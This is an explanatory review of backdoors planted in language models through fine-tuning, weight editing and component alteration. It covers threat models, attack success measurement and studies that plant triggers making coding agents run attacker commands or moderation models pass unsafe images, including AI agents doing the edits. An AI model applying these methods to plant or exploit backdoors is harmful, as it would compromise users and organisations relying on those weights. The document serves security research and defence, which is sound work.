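# Backdoors planted through fine-tuning in open-weight and API-tuned language models: threat models and their assumptions

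## How models are adapted after release, and what a backdoor is

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights (also called parameters), billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training a capable model from scratch costs more than most organisations can afford, so they adapt a model that somebody else has trained to their own work. Many download an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can copy, run and change. Others send their data to a company that trains and hosts the model for them. Both groups usually rely on weights whose full history they cannot see.

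An attacker can use that reliance to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen condition holds. The condition is called the trigger and is usually something in the model's input. The payload is what the model then says or does. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, built a backdoor into a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands on a user's behalf. Their trigger is a comment in a source-code file, and their payload is a command that uploads the user's stored credentials to the attacker. Without the comment, the agent carries on with its task.

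The idea of a backdoor comes from image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a street-sign classifier to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs whenever they carried a particular sticker, while losing less than 1% in accuracy on ordinary images. They already considered that such a model could come from a cloud service that trains it for a customer or from an online repository where a customer downloads it.

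### One model's route from training to users

Composer 2, a coding model that the software company Cursor launched in March 2026, depended on several companies, which have published enough to trace it step by step.

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text and gains most of its knowledge. Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, made Kimi K2.5 by continuing the pretraining of its existing model Kimi-K2-Base on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, according to *Kimi-K2.5*, a documentation page from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which hosts the model.

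After pretraining, a model continues whatever text it receives. It does not reliably follow instructions or decline dangerous requests, so developers train it to do both in a further stage, often called alignment training. They use two methods, both of which their customers also use later.

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects example inputs and the responses the model should give, then adjusts the weights to make those responses more probable. Whoever writes the examples therefore decides what the model imitates. Training reduces the loss, which is the sum of −log p over the tokens of the desired response, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct token. A token adds almost nothing to the loss when p is close to 1, and its contribution grows as p approaches 0.

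Reinforcement learning trains a model without written answers. The model attempts a task, a checking program or another model scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, shows how developers can combine methods. For the largest model, the team used reinforcement learning to train five specialist models in areas such as search and tool use, then merged their weights into one model in a few minutes. The team then used supervised fine-tuning to fill the gaps in the merged model.

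Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 as a checkpoint, a complete saved set of weights. People who download a checkpoint rarely learn what went into it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. *K2-Horizon*, released two months later with its training data, logs and intermediate checkpoints, is an exception.

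Cursor then took control of the model. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 for its speed and its results on tests of coding knowledge, tracking a program's state, and predicting Cursor's own code. A backdoored model can pass such tests of ability as long as the trigger is absent. Cursor trained the model further on mostly code, gave it a short round of supervised fine-tuning, and finished with reinforcement learning that updated every weight, using tasks and rewards that Cursor chose.

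Another company, Fireworks AI, ran the copies of the model that attempted those tasks. After each training step, Cursor uploaded the change in the weights to shared cloud storage, and Fireworks' machines used it to rebuild the current model. Cursor then used the attempts they generated for its next update. Cursor also had access to Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks' platform, according to a Moonshot statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison, 2026). The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reported that Cursor did not disclose the base model at launch, and that it became known only after Moonshot employees looked into Composer 2. This is an ordinary commercial arrangement, so it fairly represents what a customer has to trust, though none of these accounts describes a backdoor in either model.

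Many organisations also compress a model before they run it. The usual technique is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. Quantization shrank the largest *K2-Horizon* model from 706 to 214 gibibytes, and the released version lost 0.74 points on the average of three benchmarks. Companies other than the developer can also compress a model. AMD and NVIDIA each publish a 4-bit version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and NVIDIA states on its page, *Kimi K2.5 NVFP4* (2026), that it neither owns nor developed the model. A firm that downloads one of these files depends on the company that compressed it as well as on Moonshot, and it cannot check the file against the original's digital fingerprint, because rounding has changed the weights.

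Cursor's method, full fine-tuning, produces a new file as large as the old one. A cheaper alternative is an adapter, a small set of weights that changes the base model's behaviour when someone loads the two together. The most common method, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W holds 16.8 million numbers. If B and A are 128 wide, they hold about 1.05 million in total, one sixteenth as many. The K2 Team used adapters of that width to speed up text generation in its 7-billion-parameter model, whose weights stayed frozen. Because an adapter is a small separate file, people also share it separately, and its author often has no connection to the maker of the base model.

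When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, an interface to a provider's servers, the customer uploads data and the provider trains the model, hosts it and keeps the weights. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. In May 2026 it shut out organisations that had never used the service, and in July those that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Customers who remain active can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to the company's notice as quoted in a thread on its developer forum, *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, so a flaw in a tuned model can remain in use after the fine-tuning service closes. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service that gives customers more control over training.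 They supply the loss and the rewards as well as the data, while the company runs the computing infrastructure.

An attacker can therefore act before, during or after a customer's fine-tuning. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the whole literature by that timing.

### Defining and measuring a backdoor

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, define a backdoor as a switch between two policies. A policy is a rule that gives, for every observation o, the probability of each possible action or output. Let N be the model's normal policy, M the malicious one and t the trigger. The backdoored model π then behaves as follows:

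π(o) = M(o) if o contains t

π(o) = N(o) otherwise

The same weights produce both the model's ordinary behaviour and its response to the trigger. Gu and colleagues explained why this makes a backdoor hard to see. The simplest design would add a second network to detect the trigger, but the customer usually specifies the model's architecture and would notice the addition. The attacker therefore has to find weights that both recognise the trigger and do the ordinary work, so a defender has no separate part to find and delete.

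The word "contains" has to be read broadly. Triggers in published attacks include single tokens, long templates, topics, changes of language and even numerical vectors below the level of text, and Li and colleagues accordingly treat a trigger as a class of conditional patterns. The formula still works if "o contains t" is replaced with "o has property P", where P is any property that an input either has or lacks, which is how Gu and colleagues wrote the condition for images. The type of trigger matters in practice because an innocent user is unlikely to type a rare phrase but may well raise a topic.

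Real models only approximate the switch, and two measurements show how closely. The attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the payload appears. Clean performance is how well the model does its ordinary work without the trigger. An attacker wants a high attack success rate and unchanged clean performance, since a customer who sees poor results will reject the model.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example of a backdoor. A model learns to name capital cities, and to give the right answer even when the user suggests a wrong one. The attacker puts a short phrase in front of some of the training questions and rewrites the answers to those questions to agree with the user. After training, the model still corrects a mistaken user unless the phrase comes before the question, in which case it agrees with the mistake.

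Suppose a tester writes 100 such questions, each with a wrong suggestion, and asks every question once without the phrase and once with it:

| Model | Correct answers, no phrase | Agrees with wrong suggestion, no phrase | Agrees with wrong suggestion, phrase present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 88 | 5 | 5 |
| Backdoored | 88 | 5 | 100 |
| Flattering | 36 | 58 | 58 |

The backdoored model has a clean accuracy of 0.88 (88/100) and an attack success rate of 1.00 (100/100). Khilar reports similar figures for language models with a few hundred million parameters; the other counts are invented for comparison. A tester who never types the phrase gets identical results from the backdoored model and the model without the backdoor.

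The flattering model shows why attack success needs a control. Its rate is 0.58, but it agrees just as often without the phrase. Zhan and colleagues therefore report attack success alongside the false triggering rate, which is how often the payload appears on clean inputs. They found a false triggering rate of zero in 100 clean tests. This is good evidence of a selective trigger, though a true rate of up to about 3% is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence.

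Published attack success rates are also hard to compare. Boisvert and colleagues count the share of whole tasks in which an agent sends data to the attacker. Zhan and colleagues start the agent partway through a task and check a single continuation for the malicious command, which gives the agent one chance to produce the malicious behavior instead of the many it has over a whole task. They also point out that a low rate does not mean safety if the attacker can try repeatedly. A backdoor that fires on 2% of triggered inputs has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of firing at least once in 50 independent attempts.

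### Four problems that resemble a backdoor

Fine-tuning can damage a model's safety training with no attacker involved. Li and colleagues found in their own tests that fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples can weaken the safety behaviour of models already trained to follow instructions. They call this change safety alignment drift. The model becomes more willing to help with dangerous requests, or refuses harmless ones, without needing a trigger. A standard safety test can detect drift but may miss a backdoor. Some attacks plant a backdoor and cause drift in the same training run.

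A model download can also contain malware, which is a separate danger from a backdoor. A backdoor lies in the weights and acts through the model's output, whereas malware can sit in ordinary program code packaged beside the weights. vLLM is a program for running models, and the launch instructions on its *Kimi K2.5* page turn on an option that lets code from the model's repository run. Malicious code there would attack the computer that loads the model, regardless of what anyone later typed into the model, and an engineer could find it by reading the code. Digital signatures and file hashes help against tampering with either the code or the weights, because they establish that a file is the one its publisher issued. A file would still have a valid signature if the publisher had planted the backdoor, and *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, observes that these checks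 do not by themselves establish that a model behaves safely.

Prompt injection does not change the model's weights. The attacker hides instructions in something the model reads while it works, such as a web page, and the model obeys them. One way to distinguish an injection from a backdoor is to feed the suspect text to a clean checkpoint of the same model. An injection may well succeed there too, because the text itself carries the instruction, whereas a backdoor's trigger can be a meaningless phrase that does nothing without the altered weights. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, count some attacks that work purely through the input as backdoors, while Li and colleagues leave such attacks out of their survey. The narrower usage is more helpful because the remedies differ. Deleting the web page ends an injection, but a backdoor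 remains until somebody changes or replaces the weights. An injection can still become a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues describe an agent that encounters an injection while collecting training data and records the harmful action, which a second model then learns from the record.

Ordinary bias is the hardest of the four to distinguish from a backdoor. If a model leans towards some answer, group or product across all its inputs, it can be distinguished in the same way as the flattering model above, because it behaves this way with or without the supposed trigger. But bias can also be conditional. Uneven training data might lead a model to give worse advice on one topic, or to people who write in one dialect, without anyone intending it. An attacker who chose that topic or dialect as a trigger could produce the same pattern of outputs. The formula for a backdoor does not include intent.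 When the condition is a natural one, behavioural tests cannot settle whether somebody planted the bias. Settling that requires evidence of how the weights were produced, such as the training data or an earlier checkpoint for comparison.

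## What a threat model has to state

The danger from a backdoor depends partly on who could plant it, who runs the model, and who can make the trigger appear. Researchers describe these circumstances in a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, wants and can do, and what the defender can see. An attack success rate means little without one, because an attack that works 95% of the time might require a stolen employee password or only a free account on a model-sharing site.

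### Attacker, trigger and defender

A threat model for a backdoor needs to state six things: the attacker's position, access, knowledge and goal; how the trigger reaches the model; and what the defender can see. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in two open-weight models that run coding agents, and their threat model covers most of these six things.

In this threat model, the attacker is an outsider who publishes a fine-tuned checkpoint. The attacker controls the training data and method but loses all control at publication, and cannot choose who downloads the model or which harness they run it in. A harness is the program that assembles what an agent reads and carries out the commands it issues. The attacker knows the wording of the instructions and tool descriptions in popular harnesses. This is a modest assumption, since anyone can connect a harness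 to a model on their own computer and record what it sends. The attacker wants to run a chosen command on the victim's machine to steal data, alter it or make it unavailable. The trigger arrives in the result of one of the agent's actions, such as the contents of a file it has opened.

This threat model doesn't describe the defender, and the results show why it should. Syros and colleagues trained the model to note in its written reasoning that it had seen the trigger. When they left those notes out of the training examples, the attack success rate on unfamiliar code repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger. The backdoor is therefore easy to detect for a victim who searches the agent's reasoning, though hard to detect from the finished work alone.

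Studies that describe the defender make different assumptions about what the defender has. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, considers both a defender who holds a clean copy of the model and one who has only the suspect file. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes a downloader who can send prompts and read replies but cannot examine the weights. This is pessimistic for an open-weight model, since anyone who has downloaded it holds the weights, though they may lack a clean original to compare them with or the skill to make the comparison. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, gives the defender a trusted set of clean examples in every scenario. Its own experiments follow no specific threat model, which makes its results harder to apply to any particular victim.

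General schemes for classifying attacks tend to omit how the trigger reaches the model. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes an adversary by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. For a backdoor, the trigger's route determines whether the attacker needs any contact with the running system. An attacker might type the trigger into a public chatbot, or leave it on a web page that an agent will read. Other triggers do not have to be delivered by the attacker. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent's standing instructions record the user's location and network address, and a particular city or range of addresses sets off the backdoor. The trigger in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) is the length of the input. An attacker who relies on such triggers cannot control when the backdoor fires. Tanveer's attacker,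 who cannot observe the victim's queries or the model's outputs, would not learn that it had fired unless the payload contacted them.

### Four kinds of access

Li and colleagues sort attackers into four access types. An attacker with training-data access can add malicious examples to the fine-tuning data but cannot modify the weights directly. An attacker with white-box parameter access can read and directly change the weights. An attacker who uses adapter distribution releases a backdoored adapter on a sharing platform for others to download. An attacker with a black-box tuning interface can only upload data to a provider's service and observe the resulting model's output.

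This is a sensible starting point, but the types mix what an attacker changes (training data and parameters) with how the change reaches a victim (adapter distribution). The attacker in *Kerkoporta* changes data and weights and then distributes a whole checkpoint, so the attack fits the first two types and resembles adapter distribution. The tuning interface type does not specify a victim. A customer who uploads poisoned data gets a poisoned model, which harms other people only if they use it or rely on its output.

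Training-data access also covers very different amounts of control. At their highest setting, Syros and colleagues trained on roughly 1,200 poisoned recordings of an agent's work and 2,400 clean ones. At poisoning rates of 10% or less, the attack never succeeded on unfamiliar repositories, so an attacker who could contribute only a small part of the data would have failed. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, assume an attacker who controls at most 0.1% of a pretraining corpus and knows nothing about the model or its later training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) defines access as a fixed number of examples instead of a share. He, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, separately record how much of the data the attacker controls, whether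 the attacker can reach the model, and at which stage the attack happens. This is clearer, though they doubt that most papers justify assuming any access to the data.

None of the four types covers the people who control the training code or the machines. In an arrangement like the one between Cursor and Fireworks AI, where weight updates pass through shared cloud storage, anyone who could rewrite the stored updates could alter the copies of the model that generate training attempts, without poisoning any data or publishing any file. Li and colleagues deliberately exclude system-level attacks on the supply chain, so this gap is a limit on their survey's scope more than an error.

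### What "white-box access" hides

An attacker can get white-box access to an open-weight model by downloading it, while the same access to a model that a company keeps on its own servers would be a serious breach. The term "white-box access" combines three abilities that an attacker obtains in quite different ways.

Anyone can read an open-weight model's parameters, study how they respond to a given input, and alter their own copy. Tanveer, for example, gave Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, a backdoor in 332 seconds by changing about 0.0002% of its parameters. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most probable next token matched the original's at every position that Tanveer checked. But altering one's own copy doesn't change the victim's. That requires write access to the weights the victim will run, which is harder to get.

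Tanveer names three attackers who might be able to replace a model distributed under an existing name: a malicious maintainer, someone who has taken over a publishing account, and someone who intercepts the file between a download site and the user. Checking the file against a digital fingerprint obtained from the publisher through a separate channel exposes an interceptor but not a malicious maintainer. An attacker in none of these positions can still publish an altered model under a new name, but has to persuade people to choose it.

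Attack papers often don't explain how a victim would come to run the altered model. *BadEngram* (2026), which hides a backdoor in a separate memory component of a model, assumes that an adversary "obtains white-box access to an open-weight model" and distributes the altered version, and that the victim's system accepts the altered file. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) assumes that the attacker has write access before deployment. Both assumptions are reasonable in a study of whether weights can carry a certain backdoor, but they don't show how often anyone would run those weights.

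### From a laboratory result to harm

An attack that works in a laboratory causes harm outside it only if five conditions hold.

| Condition | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Planting | The model acquires the trigger and payload | Training or editing does not produce the behaviour |
| Adoption | A victim runs the weights, or trains on the poisoned data | Nobody chooses them, or a check rejects them |
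| Survival | The behaviour outlasts the victim's tuning, merging and compression | Later training overwrites it |
| Activation | The trigger appears in use and the payload follows | Nobody meets the trigger, or the model ignores it |
| Payoff | The payload achieves what the attacker wanted | A permission check blocks the command |

The order can vary. With poisoned data, adoption comes before planting, because the victim's own training run plants the backdoor.

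*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) divides a backdoor attack into two phases, injection and activation. This matches what most experiments measure, but it leaves out most of what depends on the victim. The attack success rate is also calculated only from tests that already contain the trigger, so it does not measure how often a real user would encounter the trigger.

An attacker with complete control of the weights can still fail to plant a backdoor. In Tanveer's main round of attempts, only eight of 18 models produced the full target text. A backdoor planted through poisoned data may also not survive training. As He and colleagues point out, an attacker usually loses control of the data once it enters a training pipeline, and later stages can dilute its effect.

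A threat model also has to state the attacker's payoff, which is easy to overlook because a successful payload looks like the end of the attack. The Phi-2 backdoor that needed so few changes only printed a short marker. When Tanveer tried to make Phi-2 produce a longer request to use a tool, the result scored 0.22 on a scale where 1 means the complete text. Even a complete request has no effect until other software reads, authorises and executes it. Sometimes the last barrier is a person, who is a weak one. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) reports that many participants in its user study accepted vulnerable code from an AI assistant, and an earlier study of poisoned models found the same. EviLLM works through a compromised browser or account rather than a backdoor, but the user still has to decide whether to accept the code.

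### Two attacks with the same success rate

*MetaBackdoor* reports attack success rates of about 97% to 100% across three models, so laboratory rates near 100% are realistic. Suppose two attackers have each planted a backdoor with a 99% success rate. Attacker A publishes the model from a new account and uses a rare phrase as the trigger. Attacker B has a well-known account and uses a topic that customers often raise. Every input in this table except the 99% is invented.

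| Step | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations considering the model | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that adopt it | 0.1% | 5% |
| Chance that the backdoor survives | 50% | 80% |
| Chance that the trigger appears in use | 2% | 60% |
| Chance that the payload then follows | 99% | 99% |
| Chance that the payload does harm | 10% | 40% |
| Expected number of organisations harmed | 0.0099 | 95.04 |

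A can expect to harm 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.0099 organisations, which is about a 1% chance of harming anyone. B can expect to harm 95, about 9,600 times as many. If B's attack success rate fell from 99% to 50%, the expected number would still be 48. Raising the success rate from 50% to 99% only about doubles the harm, whereas adoption and the frequency of the trigger can vary by factors of hundreds or thousands. A full estimate would also multiply by the size of each loss, since 95 organisations that show an unwanted advertisement may lose less than one whose passwords leak.

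The example gives each organisation a single encounter with the trigger. Repeated encounters raise the risk, though by less than simple multiplication would give. In the strongest case Hu and colleagues tested, the payload appeared in 50.9% of individual attempts. When they tried each prompt 32 times, it appeared at least once for 92.7% of prompts. If the attempts had been independent, 32 of them would have been almost certain to produce the payload at least once for every prompt. Some prompts evidently fail repeatedly, so an attacker is less likely to succeed with 32 tries at one prompt than with one try at each of 32 different prompts.

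### Why the conditions depend on one another

The probabilities can be multiplied only if each one is conditional on the earlier steps. For example, the probability of survival must be the probability that this particular backdoor survives among the people who adopted this model. An attacker who makes one step more likely to succeed often changes the probability of another.

In an extreme case from Tanveer's results, Phi-4-mini produced the full target text, which counts as successful planting, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from about 33 to 10,894. Nobody would adopt a model so badly damaged. Syros and colleagues found milder damage in their smaller model, whose score on a set of command-line tasks fell from 31.0% to 24.1% when they planted the backdoor. A short period of reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks then raised the score to 35.6%,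 above the original model's, while the attack success rate rose slightly, from 94.8% to 96.2%. They argue that better performance gives victims a reason to adopt the backdoored model. The evidence for this is mixed, because the larger model finished at 36.5%, below its original 40.9%, and an honest developer could apply the same reinforcement learning to a clean model.

The choice of trigger affects when a backdoor activates, how easy it is to notice, and how likely it is to survive later training. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) compares a backdoor that fires on every input with one that waits for a trigger. Anyone who samples a few outputs will notice the first. For the second, the attacker prefers a phrase that is likely to recur in the victim's later training, and can use public datasets to guess which phrases those are.

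Activation also depends on the harness in which the adopter runs the model. Syros and colleagues' smaller model had an attack success rate of 97.0% in Claude Code, the harness that had shaped its training examples. The rate fell to 74.0% in Pi and to 37.3% in Codex CLI, where the model has to express commands differently. The attacker cannot choose the victim's harness, so no single rate describes the attack.

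An attacker who will accept any victim can tolerate such losses. Suppose an attack has a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting all five conditions and harming a given adopter. With 3,000 independent adopters, the chance of harming at least one is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. An attacker targeting one particular organisation still has a one-in-a-thousand chance, and can improve it only by learning which model the organisation will choose, how it will train that model and which harness it uses. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) use this reasoning in *Watch your steps* to argue that a fragile attack can still be dangerous if it works for a non-negligible share of users.

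However, real adopters are not fully independent, because many compress models in the same way. If a common compression method destroys a backdoor, the backdoor will fail for everyone who uses that method. When Tanveer rounded the weights of four successfully backdoored models to 8 bits, none still produced the complete target text.

An attacker can also use the trigger to select victims. Syros and colleagues built a version that fires only if the harness offers a tool specific to Claude Code. For the larger model, the attack success rate was 95.0% with the tool present and zero without it. This lets an attacker distribute a model widely and harm only one group of users, but those users still have to adopt the model.

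The five conditions also have to cover attacks that lack a usual element. Hu and colleagues used file paths containing a company's name as the trigger. The victim's own request supplied the trigger, so the attacker didn't have to deliver it, and activation depended on where the agent worked. In Gloaguen and colleagues' attack, the trigger is the victim's own fine-tuning rather than an input, so survival and activation are a single event. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered only the chat template, a small program packaged with a model that formats each conversation. Their attacker changes neither data nor weights and so fits none of the four access types, but still needs a victim who adopts the file, keeps its template, meets the trigger and is harmed by the result.

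## A backdoored checkpoint that users then fine-tune

An attacker who publishes a checkpoint has full control over it until the upload but cannot change users' copies afterwards. Planting a backdoor is easy to attempt, because the attacker works on a private copy and can test it as often as they like. Making the backdoor survive is harder, because users may train the model on thousands of new examples or round its weights to save memory, without the attacker knowing.

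The attacker can present the checkpoint as new work or re-upload an altered copy of somebody else's model. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *Lazare, veni foras* that people who run agents on their own hardware often use a compressed, fine-tuned or merged version of a model instead of the original release, so altered weights raise little suspicion. To demonstrate the danger, the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to state one chosen falsehood, and in 2023 uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrojanMaxxing* that an attacker can also pick a name that users mistake for a trusted publisher's.

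### Training on triggered examples

The most familiar way to plant a backdoor is to fine-tune the model on examples in which the payload follows the trigger. Syros and colleagues show how much preparation this takes for a modern coding agent. They began with about 2,400 recordings of a larger model solving coding tasks correctly. In copies of some recordings, they put the trigger in the result of one of the agent's actions and rewrote the agent's next step to issue the attacker's command. They paired each altered recording with a copy that had neither trigger nor payload, because they suspected that the model might otherwise learn to issue the command after any result of that kind.

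The reported poisoning rates are ratios of poisoned to clean recordings, so they are higher than the poisoned share of the full training data, which also includes paired copies. At the 50% setting, the training data held 2,400 clean recordings, 1,200 poisoned ones and 1,200 paired copies, so the poisoned share was 1,200/4,800, or 25%. At the 25% setting, it was 600/3,600, or about 17%.

On tasks like those in the training data, the backdoor worked in 86% to 100% of tests at both settings. On unfamiliar code repositories, its average success rate was between 33% and 63% at the lower setting and between 84% and 95% at the higher one. An attacker who tested only on familiar tasks would badly overestimate how often the backdoor works at the lower setting. A publisher can use the higher setting because they control the whole training set.

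Syros and colleagues saw damage to ordinary performance on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, as well as on command-line tasks. Reinforcement learning again repaired the smaller model better. The smaller model finished at 40.9%, close to its original 42.9%, while the larger one finished at 47.3%, well below its original 54.3%. Much of the larger model's loss came from runs that timed out, and without them it came within 1.3 points of the original. A careful customer who compared the larger model with the original could notice the difference.

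Planting the backdoor took one data-centre GPU, and the repair took four. A small company or a determined individual could obtain this equipment.

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a report by Microsoft security staff, treats the same danger as a practical one. It describes poisoned checkpoints and poisoned datasets as two ways to make a coding agent run an attacker's code. Three of the five people named on the report also worked on *Kerkoporta*, so it adds little independent confirmation.

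### Editing the weights directly

An attacker can also skip training and calculate a change to the weights. This needs far fewer examples, but the attacker has to find out how the model represents the trigger internally.

*Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, published in April 2026, introduces SteerEdit, which makes a model answer harmful requests when the trigger is present. Earlier editing attacks usually forced the reply to begin with a word of agreement, but the model would often go on to refuse because its safety training was intact. SteerEdit works on the model's internal values instead. It averages them over harmless requests, which the model answers, and over harmful ones, which it refuses. The difference between the two averages is a direction that leads from refusing to complying. The edit makes the trigger push the model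 in that direction.

A constraint from linear algebra keeps the edit hidden at other times. Let W be a weight matrix, Δ the change to it, and K₀ a matrix whose columns hold the internal values that W receives on a sample of clean inputs. The method looks for a change that satisfies

ΔK₀ = 0

The new output on those inputs is then (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, the same as before the edit. The trigger produces values that differ in part from any in the clean sample, and the edit acts only on the part that differs. The guarantee is approximate in practice, because the method treats small quantities as zero and real users send inputs that the sample did not include.

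With the constraint, Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 53.5% of the requests in a demanding benchmark when the trigger was present and 2.3% when it was absent. Without the constraint, the model complied with 63.7% of them even when the trigger was absent, and it kept only 61% of its original scores on general tests, compared with 99% with the constraint. In the same comparison, supervised fine-tuning cut the model's score on school mathematics problems from 74.6% to 48.8%, while editing it with SteerEdit left the score at 74.0%.

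It is less obvious who would benefit from such a backdoor, because anyone with an open-weight model can remove its refusals from their own copy. The attacker gains something only if another organisation hosts the backdoored model and lets outsiders send it requests.

Zeng and colleagues aim at a more valuable payload, a command that an agent will run. Their method, Lazarus, uses the neurons in a model's final feed-forward layer. Each neuron receives the model's current internal state h and computes an activation

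a(h) = s(g·h) × (u·h)

where g and u are lists of weights belonging to that neuron, and s is a function that stays close to zero when its input is strongly negative. The neuron then adds a third list of weights, multiplied by a(h), to the model's running state. Many neurons are dormant, which means that switching them off hardly changes the model's predictions. Lazarus rewrites one dormant neuron for each token of the payload. Each rewritten neuron activates only when the trigger and the earlier payload tokens are present, and it then makes its own token the most probable one.

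A short payload is enough, because a command of a few tokens can download and run a program of any length. Zeng and colleagues changed seven of more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model built for command-line work. They fitted the change to 23 recorded examples, seven of which contained the trigger, and the attack success rate was 98.8%. On the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the success rate was 51.0% with 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400. They never observed the payload on clean inputs. The edited versions of Qwen each solved 37 of 88 command-line tasks and the original solved 41, but this gap could be due to chance because each task was attempted only once.

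These success rates are hard to generalize to real use for two reasons. First, the researchers mostly replayed recordings of an agent's earlier work and checked whether the edited model would predict the payload at the right point. An agent acting freely might take different steps. Second, the result depends on the harness, as it did in *Kerkoporta*. A single edit fitted to many command formats at once succeeded in 74.8% of tests in one harness, 26.2% in another, and 40.0% in a harness whose format it had not been fitted to.

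In February 2026, Claude Code, an AI agent running Opus 4.5, found that dormant neurons could be rewritten one by one and chained together, which became the central idea of Lazarus. Dabholkar and colleagues went further and left the whole job to agents. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 several vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and prohibited any training. The agents had to find a change to the weights and a trigger too faint for a person to see in an image.

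Three models that screen images for unsafe content passed 93% to 100% of triggered images as safe, while their accuracy on ordinary images changed by at most 0.02. Each completed run on these models took 1 to 2.5 hours and cost less than $30. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one of the six runs. Dabholkar and colleagues conclude that an attacker can plant a backdoor by simply asking an agent to do it. This understates their own contribution, since they also supplied editing tools, a step-by-step method and a server that scored each attempt, although such a system has to be built only once.

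Because a moderation service accepts images from the public, the attacker can submit one containing the trigger at any time and see whether it gets through. This makes the backdoor easier to activate, but the attack still requires a service to adopt the altered model.

### Altering one component

Some models have a distinct part that can hold most or all of a backdoor. *BadEngram*, from September 2026, uses a memory component. Zeng and colleagues describe an earlier attack, BadMoE, on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of their many sub-networks. BadMoE hides the backdoor in sub-networks the model rarely uses and alters the router to send triggered inputs there.

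One run in *TrojanMaxxing* shows that such an attack may need to change very few of a model's weights. The Mythos agent changed 13,829 weights, about 0.0003% of the total, in ShieldGemma 2, a moderation model with 4.3 billion parameters. The changes were in the vision encoder, which turns an image into internal values for the language model to read. After the edit, a triggered image produced the same values as a blank grey picture. The language model, which the agent had not changed, then correctly judged a grey picture to be safe.

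Whether a backdoor planted in one component survives depends on what the customer does with that component. Replacing the vision encoder removes a backdoor planted there, even if the customer doesn't know about it, while fine-tuning only the language model leaves the altered encoder unchanged.

| Way of planting | What the attacker needs | Measured attack success | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
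| Training on triggered examples | Thousands of recordings and hardware for training | 84–95% on unfamiliar repositories (Syros and colleagues) | Harms ordinary performance |
| Editing weights | Tens to thousands of examples and a way to calculate the edit | 51–99.7% in recorded contexts, observed triggers (Zeng and colleagues) | Varies with the model and harness |
| Altering one component | A model with a suitable part | At least 98% of moderated images (Dabholkar and colleagues) | Fails if the victim replaces the part |

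The percentages come from different tasks and different ways of counting, so they do not rank the methods.

### Attacks that stop working on newer models

Li and colleagues ran representative attacks under common conditions and got less alarming results. Weight-editing attacks that had worked on earlier models did not work on modern open-weight ones. These results are about planting a backdoor, since an edit that has no effect before the checkpoint is uploaded leaves no backdoor that could survive users' fine-tuning.

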